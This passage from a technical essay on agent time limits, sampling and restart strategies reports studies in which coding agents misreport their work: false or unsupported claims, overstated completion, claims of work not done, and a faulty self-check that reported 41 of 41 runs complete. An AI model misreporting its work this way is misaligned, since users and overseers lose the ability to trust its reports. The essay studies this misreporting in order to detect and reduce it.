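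The typical error of a sample average is its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of records in the sample. Here it is 40/√1,414, or $1.06. About 95 per cent of such samples have an average within $2.10 of the true one. The size of the full file hardly matters, so a sample of 1,414 is about as accurate for 50 million orders as for 50,000. The agent needs four times as many records to halve the error.

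In an example from *RADAR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, GPT-4.1 relied on too small a sample. Working without code, it had to find the average charge per mile for 171 taxi trips, to two decimal places. It worked out ten trips, which averaged $6.80, raised that figure because short trips can cost a lot per mile, and answered $7.13. The obstacle was the amount of arithmetic, not a timeout.

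The ten charges range from $3.26 to $17.66, with a standard deviation of $3.99. Even if the model had picked the trips at random, the standard error would be $1.26, too large for an estimate accurate to the nearest cent. Without the $17.66 trip, the average would be $5.59.

The agent has to multiply totals and counts by 35.4, because the sample contains only one order in 35.4. Without this scaling, it reports a total of $85,000 instead of about $3 million. The scaled total has a standard error of about $53,000, or 1.8 per cent. The scaled count of late orders is much less precise, with a standard error of about 185, or 18.5 per cent, because the sample contains only about 28 late orders.

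Scaling up also works only if the agent knows what is missing. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the records of a simulated food-delivery company. One task was to work out how many location reports the couriers' app sent each month. The app sent a report every half hour while a courier was idle, but the database kept only the hourly ones. Of the 47 completed runs, 46 got all twelve monthly counts wrong, although the grader allowed an error of 1 per cent. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5, at a very high effort setting, added the missing half-hourly reports. These agents had not sampled the data, but the same problem arises when a subset leaves out more of one kind of record than another, and no single multiplier can then correct the count.

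A sample of 2.8 per cent of the orders has a 2.8 per cent chance of containing the largest one. Otherwise the agent reports a smaller one. This does little harm if the largest orders are all about the same size, but a lot if one is far bigger than the rest.

Counts of distinct values also come out too low, unless the sample happens to include every value. The 1,414 orders come from about 1,336 customers. Multiplying by 35.4 gives about 47,000 customers, nearly five times too many. Better statistical methods use the number of values that appear only once or twice in the sample, but these can still be far off if many values are rare.

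The closest pair is the hardest of these to find. The sample must contain both records, and the chance of that is

(1,414 / 50,000) × (1,413 / 49,999) ≈ 0.08 per cent.

The chance that a random sample of the file contains the right pair equals the share of all pairs that the search examines. Half the file contains the right pair only a quarter of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of including it, the agent needs about 95 per cent of the records, which saves only a tenth of the comparisons.

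The wrong pair may be much farther apart than the right one. If the records have two numerical columns and are spread evenly over them, the closest pair among 1,414 records is typically about 35 times as far apart as the closest pair among 50,000.

### The first rows of a file

All these results assume a random sample. An agent in a hurry may take the first rows instead, because that is faster:

```python
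first = pd.read_csv("orders.csv", nrows=1414)
random = pd.read_csv("orders.csv").sample(n=1414, random_state=1)
```

The first line stops reading after 1,414 rows, while the second loads the whole file before selecting any. Loading may be the step that timed out.

The first rows are as good as a random sample if the file is in random order, but many files are sorted. Suppose the 50,000 orders run from January to December and the average order rises steadily from $40 to $80, so the average for the whole year is $60. The first 1,414 rows cover about ten days in January and average about $41. The standard error doesn't include this bias, because it measures only the error from random sampling. The agent might report $41, give or take $1, and be wrong by $19.

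Reading more rows corrects this error slowly. The first 25,000 rows average $50, which is still $10 too low. The agent has to read about 95 per cent of the file to get within $1 of the true average, whereas a random sample of 1,414 orders typically comes about as close.

Sorting the file differently causes different errors. If it is sorted by region, the first rows may all come from one region, and nothing in them shows that the others exist. If the smallest orders come first, both the average and the maximum are too low. If the largest come first, the average is too high, but the maximum is correct.

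Agent software can introduce the same bias by shortening a long result before the model reads it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined a harness that kept only the beginning of any result over a fixed length. Only 2.5 per cent of 864 recorded results were too long, so the fault was easy to miss, but it affected half of the calls that listed running processes. In a trace from a real system of 21 containers, one result was 5.6 times the permitted length, and the cut removed the whole class of evidence that could have identified the service causing the problem.

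A shortened result can also cause errors in later steps. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes an agent that reproduced only 55 rows of a 74-row result, then applied the next filter to those 55. In 96 of 99 failed turns of this kind, almost all the agent's rows were real but the set as a whole was wrong, so checking individual rows would not have revealed the problem.

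### Finding nothing

Finding no match in part of the data does not show that none exists. Suppose 10 of 50,000 payments are fraudulent and an agent checks a random sample of 1,414. It has a 75 per cent chance of finding no fraud. If it then reports that there is no fraud, rather than that it found none in the sample, its answer is wrong.

If a random sample contains no fraud, widespread fraud is unlikely. A file with 105 fraudulent payments would yield a sample with at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. The agent can therefore say, with about 95 per cent confidence, that fraud affects no more than about 0.2 per cent of payments, but this is not enough if even one fraudulent payment matters.

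However, a match is conclusive even if the search covered only part of the data. One pair of identical records proves that the file contains duplicates. Likewise, if the closest pair in a subset is 0.8 apart, the closest pair in the whole file is at most 0.8 apart.

The agent cannot make the 95 per cent statement if it chose which part of the data to examine. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, reports that some agents tested only genes they had listed themselves, instead of the whole dataset. Such a search cannot find a gene that the agent did not already suspect. The study counts this among failures where agents replaced the task's criterion with their own. Excluding Grok 4.3, which mostly failed in other ways, such failures made up 22 to 34 per cent of the failed attempts that the study grouped by cause.

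### Do agents disclose partial answers?

The same computation can support an honest answer or a misleading one. An agent that has searched 1,414 records could write: "Records A and B are the closest pair among 1,414 chosen at random from 50,000. I checked 0.08 per cent of all pairs." The user then knows the question is still open. If the agent writes only "Records A and B are the closest pair", the answer is almost certainly wrong, and the user has no reason to doubt it. A program that reads too few rows runs without an error message, and *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns that silent errors of this sort "look like normal completions".

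In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents and found that the agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave out a lot, but a user who reads only the summary may never learn about a setting, such as `nrows=1414`, that changes what the answer means.

Coding agents also often make false claims about their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. These claims included wrong numbers, mistaken technical explanations and exaggerated success. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, the most common problem was overstating how complete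 the work was (32 per cent).

In *Into the Unknown*, 68 of 135 submissions claimed work that the agent had not done. Of the 15 submissions from each model, the number making such claims was 1 for GPT-6 Astra, 2 for Claude Opus 5.5, 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 9 to 12 for each of the other six. GPT-6 Astra also graded the submissions, so its own low count may be less reliable.

None of these studies, which cover software development and research projects, measured how often agents disclose that they retried on only part of the data. They do show that claims of complete work need checking. Admissions of incomplete work seem more reliable. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

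An agent can also make a false claim because its own check is faulty. Lee and colleagues describe a project in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of methods at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then based its completion check on the program's schedule instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs were missing. A retry on a subset can go wrong in the same way. If the agent checks only that it processed every row it loaded, 1,414 of 1,414 looks complete. It has to compare the count with the 50,000 rows in the original file.

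Even when an agent notices a gap and warns about it, the person who uses the number may not see the warning, because a form or dashboard may take only the number. In the *Argo-Bench* task on location reports, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, then submitted the count anyway.

Instructions for saving resources don't always require agents to disclose what they leave out. *EDGE* (2026), a system that traces errors made by groups of agents, has a repair template for steps that run out of memory or computing power. Under the template, the agent must work in chunks, limit the scope or summarise intermediate results, and must not fabricate skipped outputs. The final checks require an explicit chunk or limit, a smaller scope and no fabricated results. An agent could pass them all without telling the user which data it had skipped.

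Software can catch many false reports if it has the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their list of common reporting problems. It found 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent.

### When a subset is the right choice

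Programmers routinely test new code on a small part of the data, and agents have good reason to do the same. A misspelled column name causes an error on 100 rows just as it does on 50,000, and the agent finds out in a fraction of a second. But a successful test shows only that the code can handle those rows. If the date format changes at row 40,000, a test on the first 100 will miss it.

A small run also helps the agent predict how long the full one will take. If the pair search takes one second on 1,414 records and the full file has 1,251 times as many pairs, the full search will take about 1,251 seconds. The agent can therefore tell before starting it that it needs a faster method to finish within a 30-second limit.

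Sampling can also give the final answer when the user wants an estimate. For example, a random sample with its standard error is enough for an analyst who needs to know whether the average order is nearer $50 or $70.

*A Hypergraph-Based Framework for Exploratory Business Intelligence* (2026) tested sampling on business queries, with sample sizes from 10,000 to 10 million. One of its methods kept the error below 2 per cent at every size. A sample of 10 million was only slightly more accurate than one of 1 million but took nearly ten times as long. Some exact computations ran out of memory, and in such cases a sample may be the only way to get an answer. The researchers could measure the error only where they also had an exact result, so a user without one has to rely on the error the agent calculates from the sample.

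## How high should a limit be?

The best limit depends on how many programs never end, how long the others take, and how bad it is to wait or to stop a program that would have finished. A developer who can estimate these can calculate the limit.

### Is a program that is still running endless?

Let p be the share of programs that never end, and S(L) the share of the rest that are still running after L seconds. Of all programs, a share p + (1 − p)S(L) is still running at that point, and p of that is endless. A program still running at L is therefore endless with probability

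q(L) = p / (p + (1 − p) S(L)).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 programs never end, so p = 0.02. If 5 per cent of the other 980 are still running at the limit, the limit stops 49 slow programs along with the 20 endless ones, and a stopped program has a 29 per cent chance of being endless. If only 0.2 per cent are still running, it stops about two slow programs, and the chance rises to 91 per cent.

*TraceLab* (2026) measured how long coding agents' tool calls take in practice. Of Claude's calls, 70 per cent took less than a second and 4.9 per cent took more than a minute, but those long calls made up 92 per cent of the total tool time. The figures cover all tools, including ones that only read or edit files.

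Across Claude and Codex, the average call took 16.8 seconds. If Claude's own average was about the same, a one-minute limit would have reduced it to about 4.3 seconds. This would have saved three quarters of the tool time but stopped one call in twenty, so whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how useful those calls were.

### The cost of one more second

Let c be the cost of letting a program run for another second, and K the cost of a false stop. Let h(t) be the chance per second that a program still running after t seconds finishes with a correct result. One more second costs c and has a chance h(t) of avoiding the loss K. Waiting is worthwhile while h(t) × K is greater than c, so the harness should stop the program when

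h(t) < c/K.

Minimizing the total cost of a limit leads to the same rule. If every program that ends gives a correct result, the average cost per program is c times the average running time up to L, plus K(1 − p)S(L) for false stops. Raising L by a second adds c for each program still running and saves K for each one that finishes in that second. The best limit is where the total added equals the total saved.

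Suppose a machine costs $0.36 an hour, so c is $0.0001 a second, and a false stop costs $0.50, which is K. Then c/K is 0.0002, and the harness should stop a program when fewer than one in 5,000 of the programs still running finish each second, or about 1.2 per cent a minute. If a user whose time is worth $36 an hour is also waiting, c rises to $0.0101 a second and the threshold to about one in 50 each second.

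The best limit also depends on how quickly the slow programs finish. This table keeps p at 0.02 and compares two made-up patterns:

| Share of ending programs still running after L seconds | Best limit, nobody waiting | Best limit, user waiting |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−L/20), an average of 20 seconds with few very long runs | 188 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 1/L from the first second, with many more very long runs | 471 seconds | 31 seconds |

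If waiting counts a hundred times less, the best limit in the first row only about doubles, because almost every program that will end has ended by then. The same change raises the limit in the second row fifteenfold. In *TraceLab*, a few long calls took up nearly all the time, which looks more like the second row, so for real agents it probably matters a lot how much waiting counts.

Researchers worked out similar rules for telephone queues. In *A model for rational abandonments*, Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000) modeled callers who weigh the value of being served against a constant penalty per minute of waiting. In their basic model, a rational caller either hangs up at once or waits until someone answers. *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* describes a modified version in which some callers will never get through. The longer a caller has waited, the less likely an answer becomes, so it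 makes sense to hang up after a while.

Endless programs have the same effect in the first row of the table. If every program ended, a running program's chance of finishing would stay at one in 20 each second, and the harness would never have a reason to stop it. When 2 per cent of programs are endless, they make up a growing share of those still running, so the chance falls towards zero.

The rule can fail if h(t) falls and later rises. Suppose an agent runs queries that take under a minute and training jobs that take at least ten. Hardly anything finishes between one and ten minutes, so a harness that applied the rule second by second would stop every training job. The developer should instead compare the total cost of several limits, or set a separate limit for each kind of work.

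### What a developer has to measure

A developer can estimate h(t) without knowing how many programs are endless. For each minute, the developer only needs to count the programs still running at its start, including any endless ones, and find the share that finish correctly before it ends.

Ordinary logs contain nothing beyond the current limit, so the developer has to let some programs run longer. This takes a lot of data. If 5 per cent of runs last more than a minute, 10,000 runs provide 500 long ones. At the threshold of 1.2 per cent a minute, only about six of those would finish in the next minute.

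K is harder to estimate than c, because the consequences of a false stop can range from one extra turn to a wrong answer that the user acts on.

Stopping an agent at a per-task limit sometimes does no harm because the work is already done. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested coding agents on a private set of 256 tasks. Of 81 attempts that reached the wall-clock limit, 22 had already produced a patch that passed the tests. K should therefore be an average over the kinds of work the limit would stop.

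### Raising the limit after each stop

A harness can start with a low limit and raise it after each stop. Suppose the first limit is one second and each new limit is twice the last. A program that needs T seconds, with T greater than 1, fails under every limit shorter than T and finishes under the first one that is long enough. Call that limit 2^k. The failed runs take

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 seconds.

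The previous limit, 2^(k−1), was shorter than T, so 2^k is less than 2T. The failed runs together therefore take less than 2T, and the final run takes T, so the program finishes after less than 3T in total.

The plain pair search needs about 1,250 seconds. It fails under the eleven limits from 1 to 1,024 seconds, using up 2,047 seconds, and then finishes under the next limit. The total is 3,297 seconds, or 55 minutes instead of 21. The NumPy version needs 25 seconds and finishes after a total of 56 seconds.

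Doubling the limit wastes time if nobody checks the program between runs. A harness that automatically reran every program with doubled limits, up to a top limit, would spend up to three times as long on correct programs and almost twice as long on endless ones as one that started with the top limit. Doubling helps when an early stop lets the agent reread its code. If the agent spots a missing `i = i + 1` after one second, it avoids almost the whole wait, and if it finds no mistake, it can ask for more time.

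Doubling from a one-second limit usually starts too low when each stop uses up a turn. The pair search would take twelve turns, close to LangChain's default cap of 15. With a starting limit of 30 seconds, it would take seven runs and 3,140 seconds in total. Doubling also needs a maximum, because otherwise an endless program would keep getting more time.

### Restarting a randomised algorithm

Doubling works when the program takes the same time on every run. Some algorithms make random choices, so their running time varies even on the same data. *On Universal Restart Strategies* defines a Las Vegas algorithm as one that always gives a correct answer when it ends, but whose running time is random. Stopping a slow run of such an algorithm and starting again can save a lot of time.

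For example, suppose each run has an even chance of finishing after exactly one second and otherwise never ends. Restarting after every second takes two seconds on average. If the limit instead starts at one second and doubles after each failed run, the average time is infinite. The chance of needing exactly k runs is 1/2^k, and those runs take 2^(k−1) seconds in total, so each possible value of k adds half a second to the average, and there are infinitely many values.

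Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman solved the general problem in 1993. If the spread of running times is known, the best strategy is to use one well-chosen limit over and over. If it is unknown, they proposed the limits

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The sequence keeps returning to short limits, in case a run happens to finish quickly, but also tries longer ones. In the example it takes about 2.2 seconds on average. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) summarises the guarantee: if the best possible strategy takes an expected time ℓ, the sequence takes at most a constant multiple of ℓ log ℓ, and no strategy designed without knowledge of the running times can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

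Restarting doesn't help when a harness reruns the same deterministic program on the same data, because the program follows the same steps each time and no run will finish early by luck. With the Luby sequence, the plain pair search would take about 6.6 hours, because the harness would keep retrying limits that had already failed. Programmers have to randomize a search algorithm before restarts can help, for instance by shuffling the order in which it tries the options.

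### When the agent writes a new program

The result may apply when an agent writes a new program after each stop, because the new program may be faster. Suppose an agent is equally likely to write the NumPy search, which takes 25 seconds, or the plain one, which takes 1,250. Without a limit, the agent waits 638 seconds on average. With a 30-second limit and a new program after each stop, the average wait is 55 seconds, plus the time the model needs to write the extra programs.

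Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman's 1993 guarantee assumes that each run is independent of the earlier ones, but an agent normally has its failed program and the error message in its context. This may help, since an agent that knows the plain loop timed out has a reason to try NumPy. It may also lead the agent to repeat the same approach. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the harmful case, in which a failed attempt left in the context makes further errors more likely, and proves that restarting with a clean context is better in this model. A clean restart makes the attempts closer to independent, but it also discards what the agent learned from the timeout.

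For whole tasks, restarting can be much better or much worse than continuing. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) analyses an agent with a fixed total budget. If the budget allows m independent attempts of length a, and F(a) is the chance that one attempt succeeds within that time, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − F(a))^m.

Suppose the budget is an hour, and an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success within 20 minutes and 40 per cent within an hour. Three 20-minute attempts then succeed 66 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for one long attempt. But if no attempt can finish in under 25 minutes, the three short ones always fail. The paper proves that for every fixed cutoff shorter than the budget, there is some pattern of completion times for which an uninterrupted attempt does at least as well. This doesn't contradict the 1993 result, which is about the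 average time to finish without a deadline.

Restarts help most when the harness can detect which attempts are failing. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared restart policies on 47 recorded attempts. A policy based on measured chances of success at different steps restarted 30 of them, at step 7 on average, and raised the expected success rate by 13 percentage points compared with never restarting. A judge's labels worked less well because they came late in failing attempts and flagged some successful ones. An ordinary harness doesn't have these measurements, so it would probably gain less.

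Restarting a whole task also takes time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured 144 agent tasks and found that setting up the container and the agent took 31 to 48 per cent of the total time, while running tools took 13 to 24 per cent. A harness that keeps the container and clears only the model's context could avoid much of the setup, but the next attempt would start with any files that the failed one had damaged.

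### Anthropic's experiment with computing resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) offers a practical way to choose a limit, which is to raise it and see when the results change. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. The settings ranged from strict enforcement of each task's specified processor and memory allowances to no cap. The experiment did not vary the time limit, so it gives no direct evidence about how much time an agent needs.

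| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | About 6 points higher |

ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a detailed summary of the experiment, explains why fewer crashes did not raise the score at first. Most of the attempts that crashed under the strict setting were not heading toward a correct solution, so they still failed with more memory. Above three times the specification, agents could use methods that had not worked before, such as installing large libraries or running tests that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models started by installing the usual Python data-science libraries and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. A leaner program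 that used only standard Python could still succeed.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of resources and stopping it only at a higher ceiling. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief peaks in use but not so wide that it changes the scores. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the specification met both conditions. The right multiple varies between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

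A developer could test time limits the same way, by giving some agents far more time than they should need and then lowering the limit until results get worse. But the figure of three does not apply to time limits, because a memory ceiling has to allow for short peaks, while a time limit has to cover the program's whole run.

### From five minutes to eight hours

Terminal-Bench's limits have risen a great deal. In September 2025, most of its tasks had a five-minute limit, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). The company OpenBlock Labs had submitted a top score after setting every task's limit to 30 minutes, which gave its agent more time on 75 of the 80 tasks. The maintainers removed the score until the company resubmitted it with the correct limits, because extra time makes the test easier.

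Version 2.1 introduced a minimum based on each task's reference solution. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired a task with too little time, memory or processing power, they aimed for at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. If a reference solution takes 20 minutes, for example, the limit should be at least 30. A correct solution that normally takes 20 minutes would then still finish in time on a machine running at two thirds of its normal speed, but not at half speed.

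The team decided against tuning the limits for each task because that would have required many trial runs at different settings, and someone would still have had to judge which result was right. The 1.5 rule is easy to check and keeps the difficulty close to what the task's author intended, but it guarantees only that the task is possible. The team's trials with limits up to 32 times as long suggest that an agent may need many times as long as the reference solution.

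The release note for Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) describes a slightly broader check, under which a task's resources also counted as too small if a leading model's valid solution could not finish reliably.

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench replaced the separate time limits with a flat eight hours per task. The maintainers chose the benchmark's settings using Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with a lot of headroom, then picked a level that did not affect the results. The strongest models now rarely or never reach the time limit. Changing an agent's resources can change its score, so the maintainers require a new major version and fresh trials for any such change.

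The eight-hour limit applies to a whole task and would be a poor choice for a single run. Without a separate per-run limit, a longer per-task limit lets one hung command waste more time.

### The case against generous limits

A high limit uses no extra computing time when a program finishes early, so the extra time goes to programs and agents that don't. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 programs are endless. With a 30-second limit, those 20 occupy a processor core for ten minutes in total. With a 25-minute limit, they occupy it for more than eight hours, and with an eight-hour limit, for 160 hours. If the other 980 programs average 20 seconds each, they need only about five and a half hours in total.

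On a shared machine, runaway programs also delay other users' programs. *AgentLens* (2026) measured several agent frameworks and found that tool calls typically use the processor heavily. A few runaway programs can therefore push other users' correct programs past their time limits. Raising every limit in response would let the runaway programs run even longer. The cost c should include these delays, so the best limit is lower on a busy machine than on an idle one, unless the crowding also makes correct programs much slower.

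With per-task limits, the agent may also keep generating model output, which costs money. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on version 4.0, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and still sometimes ran out of time. A user waiting for an answer may prefer to hear after ten minutes, rather than eight hours, that the agent is stuck.

More time can also prolong an unproductive loop, as in the AgenticDataBench rerun. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models with three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, although pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points. Attempts with one harness, OpenCode, typically failed by going through idle turns until time ran out, so doubling the limit would mostly make those attempts take twice as long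 to fail.

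## What can be done besides stopping the program?

Raising a limit lets some correct programs finish but also lets infinite loops run longer. A harness can ease this tradeoff by recognising some infinite loops early, saving a slow program's work, or letting the agent ask for more time. The agent can also move the computation to faster software.

### Comparing the program's state

If a loop starts two passes in a row in the same state and nothing outside the program changes, it will never end, because each pass will repeat the last. *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt* (Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues, 2011) uses this fact to detect infinite loops in running programs. Jolt's compiler marks where each loop in a C program begins and ends. When a user suspects that the program is stuck, Jolt attaches to it and records which memory locations each pass writes to and the values left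 there. If two passes in a row leave the same values in the same locations, Jolt reports an infinite loop.

This would work on the broken counter loop. Both `total` and `i` start at 0, so `total = total + i` leaves `total` at 0, and two passes are enough to show that nothing changes. If `i` had started at 1, `total` would go up by 1 on every pass, so Jolt would not detect the loop even though it would still never end.

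Carbin and colleagues tested Jolt on eight known infinite loops in five command-line programs. It detected seven, each in less than 0.6 seconds. It missed a loop in `indent`, a program that formats C code, which added a character to an output buffer on every pass. Jolt's markers slowed the programs by up to 8.6 per cent even when nobody was using Jolt to look for loops.

Eight loops are too few to predict how many of an agent's infinite loops Jolt would catch. In the previous section's example, 20 of 1,000 programs were endless, and a 25-minute limit let them occupy a processor core for more than eight hours. If Jolt caught seven in eight of them early, they would occupy it for about one hour.

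Carbin and colleagues suggest extending Jolt to ignore variables that cannot affect when the loop ends, so that it could catch more infinite loops. It would then catch the version that starts with `i` at 1, since that loop's condition depends only on `i`. It would still miss the loop in Hugging Face's test, where `i` keeps falling as long as it is below 3. To catch that one, a tool has to determine that `i` never reaches 3 as it falls.

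State comparison causes few false stops. The pair search changes `j` on every pass, so Jolt would let it run. But a loop that waits for another thread can look the same on every pass until that thread acts, and Jolt may wrongly report it as infinite. Jolt also works only on programs built with its own compiler, so the interpreter would have to do the comparison for an agent's Python code.

Jolt can also force the program out of the loop and let it continue, which helps someone with unsaved work. When `indent` was stuck in an infinite loop, killing it left the user with an empty source file, while forcing it out produced a correctly formatted one. A forced exit is riskier for an agent. The broken counter loop would go on to `print(total)` and output 0 instead of 45, which the model could mistake for a normal result. A later tool, Bolt (Kling, Misailovic and colleagues, 2012), can also help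 a program escape from loops that are merely slow. If a harness forced the pair search out of its loop, the program could return the closest pair found so far as if it were the final answer.

### Predicting whether a program will end

No method can decide for every program whether it will end, but a language model can make a good guess from the code. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* tested five models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software verification competition. About a third of the programs could run forever on some input. For each of those, the model also had to describe an infinite path through the program, and a separate tool checked the description.

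| Model | F1, programs that always end | F1, programs that can run forever | Correct "can run forever" answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 41% |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27% |

F1 combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the relevant programs it found, and a perfect score is 1. Under the competition's own scoring, which heavily penalises wrong answers, GPT-5 would have come second to PROTON, a specialised tool. To reach that score, GPT-5 answered each question ten times, and the result counted as "unknown" whenever its answers disagreed.

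Judging from its results, GPT-5 recognised about 98 per cent of the programs that can run forever and wrongly flagged about 1.7 per cent of the others. If a harness used GPT-5 to check all 1,000 programs in the earlier example before running them, the model would flag nearly all of the 20 endless programs, but also about 16 of the 980 that end. Almost half of the warnings would be false, so refusing to run flagged programs would be a mistake.

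The same check is much more useful once a program has reached a time limit. In that example, if 5 per cent of the programs that eventually end run past the limit, 20 endless programs and 49 slow ones are still running at that point. At the same error rates, GPT-5 would wrongly flag about one of the slow programs, so about 96 per cent of its warnings would be right. The harness could stop the flagged programs and give the rest more time. It would also avoid paying for a model call on the many programs that finish within a second.

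The error rates may be higher in practice, because slow programs may be harder to judge than typical ones. All the models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in programs with several threads. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better.

A harness could avoid almost all false alarms by acting only on predictions with a valid proof, but with GPT-5 it would catch only about 41 per cent of the programs that can run forever. The researchers also tried a simpler kind of evidence, in which the model states the condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition on its first try for 87 per cent of 40 short programs, and for 77 per cent of another 40 whose conditions involved products or squares. An agent's harness often has access to the actual inputs, so it could check them against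 the condition.

### Running slow programs in the background

A harness can also let a slow program continue without making the agent wait. Clawdbot's *Background Bash + Process Tool* (2025) describes an assistant that moves a command to the background after 10 seconds and kills it after 30 minutes, unless the model sets other values. While the command runs, the agent can do other work and check on it. The plain pair search takes about 21 minutes, so it would finish within the default limit.

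Checking too often wastes turns. An agent that checked every ten seconds would need 125 turns to follow the pair search to the end. Claude Code avoids this by notifying the model when a background command finishes, according to Machina's unofficial guide.

Running programs in the background mainly reduces false stops, because a high time limit is more practical when the agent and the user don't have to wait for the program. But an endless loop can still occupy a core for the full 30 minutes if the agent never checks on it. A background program may also overwrite files that the agent is using for something else.

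The harness may impose other limits that the agent doesn't know about. Aident's *Claude Code Background Task Dies at 30 Minutes?* describes a user whose background tasks received stop signals exactly 30 minutes apart, although some tasks survived. This single report doesn't establish a general limit. A per-task limit matters more, because it ends the attempt even if a background run is still going.

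### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved record of how far a program has got, from which a later run can continue. The pair search needs to save only the number of the next record and the best pair so far:

```python
first, best = load_checkpoint()      # 0 and None on the first run
start = time.monotonic()

for i in range(first, n):
    if time.monotonic() - start > 25:
        save_checkpoint(i, best)
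        print("Not finished. Next record:", i, flush=True)
        break
    best = compare_with_later_records(i, best)
else:
    print("Finished:", best, flush=True)
```

The program stops itself after 25 seconds, which leaves five seconds to save before a 30-second limit. Comparing one record with all the later ones takes at most a twentieth of a second, so the program checks the clock often enough. It would finish in 50 runs and lose no work between them.

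Fifty runs are too many for an agent with a cap of 15 or 30 turns. But the model has nothing to decide between these runs, so the harness could restart the program itself, as long as each checkpoint is further along than the last. This test could let an endless loop continue if the loop keeps increasing its own progress counter, and it could stop a correct program that spends a long time on a single step.

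Checkpoints don't help if the program is inside one long library call when time runs out, because it cannot save until the call returns. The harness could also kill the program while it is writing a checkpoint, so the program should write to a temporary file and then rename it, which keeps the previous checkpoint intact until the new one is complete.

An experiment on a different kind of interruption suggests that the software, not the agent, should save the record of a session. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, gave agents a sequence of 1,284 simulated student tasks, far more than a model can hold in its context. Whenever the context was nearly full, the agent handed the remaining work to a new agent. In their framework, JAZ, the harness kept a complete record of the session in a variable that the agent could pass on directly. In a second version, the agent had to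 keep its own record and copy out its instructions.

On tasks that needed information from more than 50 tasks earlier, agents with the automatic record passed 72.5 per cent, while agents in the second version passed 38.5 per cent. After several handovers, the copied instructions had lost important parts, and most agents eventually stopped keeping a record. The agents were interrupted because their context was full, not because they reached an execution limit, but an agent that has to write its own checkpoints could forget to do so in the same way.

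### A more informative stop message

Many agents learn only that a command timed out. A better message would give the limit, the progress and the remaining options. For the plain pair search, it could look like this:

```text
Time limit reached: 30 seconds for one run.
Processor time used: 29.9 seconds. The program was computing, not waiting.

The program has compared 29,967,894 of 1,249,975,000 pairs (2.4%). The closest pair so far is records 112 and 40,871, but this is not the final answer. The file checkpoint.json was saved, but the variables in memory are gone. Finishing at this speed would take about 20 minutes.

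Options:
- Use NumPy or a spatial index to search all the records faster.
- Continue from checkpoint.json in the background (limit: 30 minutes).
- Report a partial result, stating that it covers 2.4% of the pairs.
```

The harness can measure processor time by itself. If the program had used 0.1 seconds instead of 29.9, it would probably have been waiting for something, and a faster algorithm would not have helped. A figure in between could mean that the machine was busy or that the program was partly computing and partly waiting.

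The program has to report its own progress, for example by calling a small function that the harness provides. The unit used to measure progress affects the estimate of the time left. After 30 seconds, the search has finished with 603 records, which is 1.2 per cent of the file but 2.4 per cent of the work, because the first records have the most comparisons. An estimate based on records would predict about 41 more minutes instead of 20.

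A message like this could reduce pointless reruns and undisclosed partial answers. The evidence is indirect, because Xu and Wu found that better wording made a big difference after a rate limit but did not test execution timeouts. An agent trying to finish quickly might also submit the closest pair so far despite the warning, so a cautious developer could leave the pair out of the message and keep it only in the checkpoint.

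### Letting the model set the limit

The model knows whether it is about to list some files or train a neural network, so it can often choose a better limit than a developer who has to pick one number for everything. In JAZ, each block of code has 30 seconds by default. The model can change this with a comment at the top of the block:

```python
# timeout: 1500
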